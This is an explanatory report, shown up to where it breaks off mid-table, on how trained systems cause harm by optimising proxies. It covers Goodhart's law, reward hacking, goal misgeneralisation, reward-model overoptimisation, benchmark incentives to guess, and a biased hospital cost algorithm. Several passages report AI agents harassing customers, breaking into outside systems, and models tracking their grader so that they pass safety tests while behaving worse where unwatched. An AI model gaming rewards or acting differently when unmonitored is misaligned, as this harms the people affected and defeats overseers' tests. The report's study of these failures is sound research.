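# When an automated system does what it was trained to do and still causes harm

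## What it means to say a system did what it was trained to do

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Engineers choose a number that measures how well the system is doing, and a training procedure adjusts the system in many small steps until the number is good. A computer can seldom measure what people want from these systems, such as good medical care or safe driving, millions of times, so engineers choose a measurable substitute that usually goes along with it. When the substitute doesn't match what people want, a system can score well and still hurt people. Failures that may have happened this way range from a pedestrian's death in 2018, in a collision with a self-driving test car, to AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

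After such a failure, people often say that the system only did what it was trained to do. This can mean several things, and the right repair depends on which of them is true.

### One example from start to finish

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, describes a hypothetical case. (An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, as well as answering questions.) A company instructs a customer-retention agent to reduce the rate at which customers cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, and it escalates until it is harassing people.

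The paper mentions only the instruction. To see the earlier steps, suppose that the company also trained the agent for this job. The company wants customers to stay because the service is worth the money. That is the *intended outcome*, which no database records. The company does record cancellations, so it uses the cancellation rate as a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. An engineer must then write the proxy as an exact rule, the *training target*, which gives the agent one point for each customer who is still paying thirty days after a message and nothing otherwise. The agent gets the same point for a satisfied customer as for one whom the messages shamed into staying.

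What the agent does after training, here sending guilt-laden messages, is its *learned behaviour*. Whether the messages reach anyone depends on the *deployment process*, meaning the choices by which the company tests, configures, releases, supervises and withdraws the agent. These include whether someone reads a sample of the messages before launch and whether there is a limit on how many one customer can get. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between training, which influences which behaviour a system acquires, and the system's tools and permissions, which determine which parts of that behaviour can affect the world. An agent with the same bad habit, but with permission only to draft messages for a human colleague, could not have sent them to customers itself.

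The surrounding *institutions* (companies, regulators, markets and professional norms) set goals and limits for the people who build and use the system. If the sales director's bonus depends on quarterly churn, few people at the company have a reason to look for harassment.

The instruction "reduce churn" is given at deployment and doesn't change the trained system. This makes it different from a training target, though the two are easy to confuse because their wording could be identical. A general-purpose assistant whose training had nothing to do with subscriptions might also respond to "reduce churn" by harassing customers, and an investigator who looked for a faulty churn reward would find none.

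### Training by labels and training by reward

In training with labels, each example comes with a label, which is an answer that somebody recorded. The system guesses the label, a formula called the loss measures how far off the guess is, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. The system therefore learns to predict the recorded labels, whether or not they represent what people hoped they would.

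Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of an answer key. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely in similar situations. For large language models, the score comes from one of three sources, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares. People can compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences and does the scoring. An AI judge can take the people's place. Or a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code.

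Each source of reward leaves something out. Human comparisons reduce many preferences to one number, so an authoritative tone alone can win approval. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A checking program is harder to fool, but it usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as sound reasoning. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition of this problem for rewards.

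### Three readings of the phrase

"It did what it was trained to do" can mean that the system scored well on its training target, that it repeated behaviour that training had rewarded, whether or not that behaviour is still rewarded, or that it did what its designers wanted. In everyday speech, people switch between these meanings, usually without noticing.

A system can do what its training rewarded without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. The company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality and the reward meant to encourage its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words above answers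 to the same problem without them. Mentioning goblins therefore helped an answer do well on the training target, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for it.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. In those samples, the model was repeating a habit that had been rewarded in another setting. According to OpenAI, the style transferred and was then reinforced when answers containing it were used in a later round of training, in which the model learned to imitate them. But where this happened, training taught the habit directly through labels, though no engineer had chosen it as a label.

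A system can also do what its designers want and score poorly. A retention agent that lets an unhappy customer leave without a fuss does what a decent company would want, but it scores zero under the thirty-day rule.

### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and malfunction

The invented retention agent is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The fault is in the target, which rewards the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that flawed rewards or training data encourage.

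A system can also go wrong when the target is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard demonstration, which used a much simpler system than today's language models. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot, and by following it usually got the order right on the first try.

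The researchers then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, steering skilfully round the obstacles and accumulating more and more negative reward, even though it could observe the reward at every step. Nobody had rewarded it for following a partner as such. But "follow your partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earn the same score as long as the partner is right, so the training data did little to favour one over the other.

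In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits a correct training target during training but departs from it in new conditions. This can happen because two versions of a system, with different parameters, can both do well on the training data yet behave differently on new data. Which version training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, including the random numbers from which training starts. Shah and colleagues speak of a misgeneralised *goal* only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform well, and its behaviour there fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes how the system behaves and does not imply that it has desires.

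The same agent also showed *plain malfunction*. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure lost less reward, because an idle or random agent usually ends with about zero, while the agent that competently followed the wrong partner ended far below zero. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives an example from language models, in which certain odd strings triggered anomalous responses in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

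The agent that followed the anti-expert scored terribly and failed its designers, but it repeated exactly the behaviour that training had rewarded, so it did what it was trained to do under one of the three readings. The upside-down agent did not do what it was trained to do under any of them.

Writers do not distinguish these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous or nearly synonymous with reward hacking, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* counts misaligned goals as one sort of malfunction. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stopping reward hacking requires repairing the target, whereas the spheres agent already had a correct target but lacked variety in training. Shah and colleagues show the effect of variety in another small game, where agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained in 25-step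 rounds, when monsters were nearly always present, went on hoarding shields in 200-step rounds after the monsters were gone. With the same reward, an agent trained in 100-step rounds behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step rounds.

Some harms fit none of these descriptions and happen because the system lacked a fact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI system that makes a joke about death, funny on most days, to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so. The paper classes this as a mistake, which can be found only by looking at the deployment, whereas reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are properties of the system itself. That distinction is a sensible guide to where engineers should look, but it is too neat for assigning blame, because harm from a property of the system can also depend on deployment. The spheres agent's habit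 of following its partner did no damage until somebody changed the partner, and that choice was part of deployment.

### Whether a system pursues its score

Scoring well describes a system's results and leaves open whether the system aims at the reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that systems trained by reward generally do not come to aim at it. Instead, reward "chisels" habits of thought into them. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which concern recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later come to represent the fact that the button does the strengthening. Even then, training has given it no tendency to seize the button, because plans about the button have never led to a reward and so have never been strengthened.

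Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for caring about reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, and so for systems that care about it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the animals it produced mostly pursue other things. By the essay's demanding standard, a system is a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

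Turner limited the argument to one family of training methods and noted that the essay had not analysed reward training that starts from a language model. That case has become important because a language model has already absorbed a great deal of text about graders and rewards, so reward training can strengthen considerations about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. It found that, over a training run without safety training, versions of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with what they believed the grader rewarded.

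This answers part of Turner's case. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it pleases the grader as a means to another goal. Turner's optimiser, which would take the reward and leave the task undone, is rarer. One cannot tell from the score alone which kind of system one has because, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out, training favours the behaviour that each proposed motivation produces. Later, a system with habits formed by training fails where those habits do not fit, while a system that tracks its grader may behave well in every safety test and worse where nobody is grading, which makes the tests a poor guide to whether it should be released.

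### Causing a harm and answering for it

When the retention agent harasses someone, three things could be to blame. The training target counted customers who stayed out of shame as successes, the deployment process let messages go out unread, and the institutions rewarded low churn without penalising anyone for how the company achieved it. The usual way to sort these is the *but-for test*, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened had that factor been different and the rest unchanged. Adding a penalty for complaints to the reward might have prevented the harassment, and so might having an employee read the messages. Several factors can pass the test, and it does not rank them.

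Institutions are the easiest candidate to overlook because their part may not show up in any score. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes a public agency whose officers work with a predictive system. The system's accuracy improves, and written policy still promises human oversight. Over time the officers overrule the system less often, because deferring is faster and their supervisors have come to treat the score as standard practice. The agency moves staff from deliberating over cases to processing more of them, and the deployment looks exemplary by the usual measures throughout.

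A *causal attribution* is a finding about which factors produced a harm. It does not settle who ought to answer for the harm, and ordinary people separate the two questions when asked. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user had ordered the hacking. Participants saw no significant difference in how much the outcome depended on each party, but on a scale from 0 to 100 they blamed the user at 87 and the AI at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants blamed the user at 50 and the AI at 74. About 55 people responded to each version of this short fictional story, and their answers describe how people assign blame but do not show that they assign it well.

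Blaming the AI also has a practical difficulty. Engineers can retrain a system or shut it down after an incident, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that the component that acted is not subject to the deterrents that apply to a human operator. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, therefore proposes tracing responsibility through human choices, from setting the system's objective to looking after it once it is released, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. *Who Owns This Agent?* classes the retention agent's harassment as unintentional harm because the company never sought it, but expressly leaves open whether the company should be held accountable.

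## Why optimising a stand-in can make the real outcome worse

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the later, better-known paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

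Neither version specifies how bad the result is. Once a measure stops being good, pushing it higher may only waste effort or may do damage, depending on why the measure no longer tracks the outcome.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
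- *Extremal*: extreme scores come from conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings understate the damage to expect.
- *Causal*: somebody changes the measure without changing the thing it measured. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people with their own goals respond to the measure. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them.

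*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to predict, because a system's behaviour can change sharply when it optimises harder than any system has before.

### When selection disappoints and when it harms

Suppose a company must choose among many options. Each has a true value V, which the company cannot see, and a score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

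If an option scores 3, its expected true value is 1.5, because V and X have the same distribution and so on average each accounts for half of the score. The company will probably be disappointed, but the highest-scoring option is still its best choice, since an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Noisier scores lower the expected true value further. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, an option scoring 3 has an expected true value of only 0.6, though the expected true value still rises with the score.

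This changes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose one option in a thousand also has a glitch that adds 20 to its score. An option scoring 3 almost certainly has no glitch, so its expected true value is still 1.5. An option scoring 20 almost certainly has one, so V and X add up to 0 and its expected true value is 0, which means the company would do better to take the option that scored 3.

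Here a score of 26 would again be a good sign, because the glitch accounts for only 20 of those points. Errors with truly heavy tails include glitches of every size, so no bar is high enough to exclude them all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results for both cases, again with independent errors. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the options above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. If the errors have tails sufficiently heavier than those of the true value, that expected value falls back to the average of all the options, as though the company had picked at random.

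El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful because higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true values. With one common type of heavy tail, the power law, optimisation can become harmful even when selection is mild. By their rule of thumb, a score whose correlation with true value is 0.99 is not safe for selecting a group smaller than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

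If a stand-in's errors are independent of true value, choosing an option that scores above a bar can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher true value always helps an option clear the bar. Selection can do worse than chance only if the errors are related to true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the bar can push the expected true value down without limit.

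El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more familiar case, in which a recommendation algorithm changes its user's tastes. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimates how strongly the user gets hooked on past recommendations. Although measured and true satisfaction have a fairly high correlation of 0.8, the version with the highest measured score has a true score of 986, while the best available is 56,539. They present this toy model as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommenders. It does identify a weakness of tests on fixed data, which can't measure how a system will change its users.

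### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues approach the problem without any assumption about the distribution of errors. They ask whether a proxy ever puts two ways of behaving in the wrong order. Call a complete way of behaving a policy, written π, and let J(π) be the total reward that it earns on average. A true reward function (1) and a proxy (2) are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

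J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms earns more points than a larger set. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

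But the proxy is safe only because the robot's choices are so limited, and it stops being safe if the robot can also act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on a random half of days, it averages 1.5 clean rooms and half a proxy point per day. If it cleans only the attic every day, it averages one clean room and a full point, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

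Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its score can never lower the true reward. They prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, and the true reward does not score every policy the same, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score, which are useless for training. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of distinct policies, at least one unhackable proxy always exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking, but natural ways of simplifying a goal often fail to produce one.

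Skalse and colleagues themselves say that this test is very strict, arguably too strict. A proxy fails it even if the misranked behaviour is one that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but doing so would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on the true objective. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimised hand-built proxies in nine settings and got reward hacking in five.

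*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before the new training. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to the question an investigator asks after a failure, which is whether people would have been better off without the optimisation.

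### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Optimising a proxy can leave people worse off even when they value everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, such as money or attention, so past a certain point the system can raise one only by lowering another.

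"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity takes a lot of resources to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

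Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and that none of the four can go below zero. Optimising the proxy helps at first, and the total rises to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But revenue and engagement then add up to only 10, and the system can still increase them. They reach their maximum at about 7.1 each, with diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

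| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This happens even though the proxy doesn't penalise diversity. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by lowering diversity a little and using the freed attention to increase revenue. The same is true of every attribute the proxy omits, so if the optimisation converges, all of them end at their lowest possible values.

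Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the values can fall and how much people care about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not show that things get worse in any actual case. Suppose people value happiness and beauty equally and a system maximises happiness alone. In Neth's example, a world that starts with 2 units of each ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better overall. A world that starts with 3 units of each ends with the same amounts, which is considerably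 worse overall. The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and a proxy can fail on such a scale too.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they started. This condition seems a better guide to real cases because people can use evidence to argue about whether it holds. For example, they can debate whether a university department that published far more papers, all of them insignificant, would be worse than the department as it is. If it would be, nobody should maximise its paper count.

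Some proxies measure no part of the outcome and only correlate with it, as when medical cost stands in for illness or user ratings for good answers. Neth points out that the result about omitted attributes also covers these proxies, because its proof requires only that the proxy increases in whatever it measures. All these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the system can do good if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. It can also do good if people keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to keep up. Neth objects that these revisions require people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, which is difficult and was why they used a proxy. He suggests the more modest approach of watching whether things are improving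 overall and stopping the optimisation when they get worse. That can also fail, because the damage may appear late or other events may hide it.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. Because asking people to check the results at every step would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

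Wang and colleagues explain the fall as an extremal failure. Strong optimisation pushes the language model towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the reward model's training data. For those answers, the score depends mostly on surface features, probably including length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

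*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its results might break down for models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which the models it tested were too weak to do. Models have since come much closer to having that ability. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3, described in the previous section, the model's behaviour increasingly followed its beliefs about the grader. The paper's 2022 curves are therefore not a reliable guide to how far such a model can safely be optimised.

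The usual safeguard is to penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. Developers measure this drift by the KL divergence, a number that grows as the new model's answers become less like the old one's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. If a model gives, once in ten thousand answers, an output that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million, its average reward rises by 100, though it has hardly changed and its other answers are no better. With heavy tails, the original model already produces such outputs often enough that producing them slightly more often adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

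They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores of 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found nothing extreme. The best string scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers, and the original model would almost never have produced it. That failure therefore looks unlikely for these reward models. But the theory's reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice.

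Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to make the true outcome worse, so developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. They add that a trained system does not fully satisfy even its own training target, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops before it finds the best parameters.

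The second point is hard to dispute. The case for a limit depends on whether the gap between proxy and outcome is usually harmful. Maier and colleagues treat a harmful gap as the plausible default, because a gap is benign only under narrow conditions. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two reward models count against this view, but two models are too few to settle the question for the much larger systems that developers train today.

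### When a more faithful target teaches less

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that writing a training target to reflect more of what people care about can backfire. Their main example is a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a real case can be fatal, whereas a false alarm is an inconvenience. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad, it seems sensible to penalise it 99 times as heavily in the loss function.

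The researchers compared this with a system trained on an ordinary loss that ignored the doctors' priorities. They applied the priorities only afterwards, by adjusting the trained system's predictions. Then they judged both systems by the weighted loss, which the weighted system had been trained to reduce. The system trained on the ordinary loss did better in every run and at every stage of training. Adjusting afterwards also did better in a second test, on a standard set of everyday images.

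Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing the loss's effect on what the system learns from its effect on how the system chooses an answer given what it knows. The weighting is right for choosing an answer. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as investigating a patient who doesn't have it, a doctor should investigate any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%.

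Weighting a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as a false alarm during training can make a system learn less about patients' risks. Suppose two patients have a 10% and a 30% chance of pneumonia. Under a standard loss with these weights, the best predictions are about 92% and 98%. Because the weighting pushes both towards the top of the scale, the system gains less from learning to tell such patients apart. This wouldn't matter if it could learn perfectly. Since it can't, the doctors get a system that errs towards false alarms, as they asked, but is worse at distinguishing patients by risk.

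The finding covers two applications, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted losses have improved results on benchmark datasets, so it doesn't show that engineers should always leave priorities out of training. It does mean that an investigator cannot judge a training target only by how well its wording matches the intended outcome. A system can learn different things from different targets, and the target that looks further from what people want may produce the more useful system.

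### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most prominent benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. A guess scores 0.2 points on average and a blank scores zero, so the model should guess to maximise its score. This is true however unsure it is, because a wrong answer also scores zero.

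Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 questions on a 100-question test and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If wrong answers lose no marks, the model that guesses scores about 60 and the one that admits ignorance scores 50. The guesser looks more capable, though it knows no more and has given its user about 40 false answers. A benchmark is not itself a training target, but developers use benchmarks to decide which models and training methods to keep, so the scoring still favours guessers.

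Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and take away t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and the birthday guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. On the 100-question test the guesser now scores about −60, while the model that admits ignorance still has its 50.

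They want this change made to the benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a separate test for false statements would do less as long as the main scores still reward guessing. Neth's account of proxies supports them on one point. He treats benchmarks as proxies for intelligence and argues that "moving the goalpost" is often reasonable once people see how a proxy falls short.

One objection is that the right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong film title. Stating the threshold in the instructions partly solves this, because one model can then adapt to many thresholds, but somebody must still choose which thresholds count towards the published score. The penalty can also undervalue a useful system. At t = 0.75, a model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time averages −0.2 per question, which is worse than never answering.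 Better benchmarks also would not remove the commercial pressure if customers prefer an assistant that always has an answer.

Developers take a further risk if they carry the penalty over from testing into training. Autor and colleagues found that building the harm done by errors into a loss function can weaken what a system learns. They studied image classifiers, and it is an open question whether the same would happen to a language model. Still, their finding is a reason to test a penalised reward against training for accuracy first and setting the threshold for answering later.

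Counting guesses directly would not be a safe replacement either. A benchmark could do this by taking only the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reporting how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

That rate would also be a poor proxy to optimise alone. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives false answers to 6% of all questions. A model that answers half correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest has a much better rate but gives nearly as many false answers, 5%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

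## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A proxy can cause harm even when nobody pushes it to an extreme. Many American hospitals use software to help choose which patients get extra support for complicated illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

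The paper does not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, which hospitals buy from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

### What the score was for

Hospitals used the score to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the people who will benefit most. They can't identify these people from medical records alone, because the benefit depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict need.

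The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary-care doctor received information from their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

The developer had to measure "need" with something that a database records. Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in 2024, in testimony titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs". The datasets do contain bills, sick people usually cost more to treat, and the programmes exist partly to save money, so the developer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending over the coming year. In this report's terms, the intended outcome was extra help for the patients who needed it most, the proxy objective was cost, and the training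 target was a year's spending in dollars.

Predicting cost was a conventional choice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind in 2016 and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies were building similar tools.

### How an accurate prediction became a biased one

Suppose two people both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, while the other misses appointments because it's hard to get time off work or a ride to the clinic. The second person has smaller medical bills this year and, because the obstacles will probably still be there, next year too. Software trained to predict bills can learn this pattern from past claims and correctly predict that the second person's bills will be smaller. But that person then gets a lower score, and would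 have to be sicker than the first to get the same score.

This happened even though the developer had deliberately left race out of the software's inputs. Those inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. If Black patients more often face obstacles to care, the claims reflect those obstacles.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked this against the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All of the patients had insurance. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more spending on emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport and childcare, distrust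 of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

The cost predictions were sound. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so a test of the software against its training target would have found almost nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the scores are compared with illness. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

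Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. A fair selection would have included many more of them, because across the whole sample they had an average of 1.90 active illnesses, against 1.20 for white patients. A hospital that looked only at the headcount might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would be selected if Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until this was true. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

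The 46.5% figure measures how large the disparity was, but it is a poor forecast of whom better software would select. The simulation used each patient's actual illness in the year being predicted, which no software could know in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so it didn't add sick white patients whom the score had missed. People often misreport the figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to relabelling the target, but the simulation involved no retraining.

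### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data. They used the same method for all three, again left out race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the predictors on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

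The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile. The first three columns of figures give these patients' share of total costs and illnesses.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
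| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

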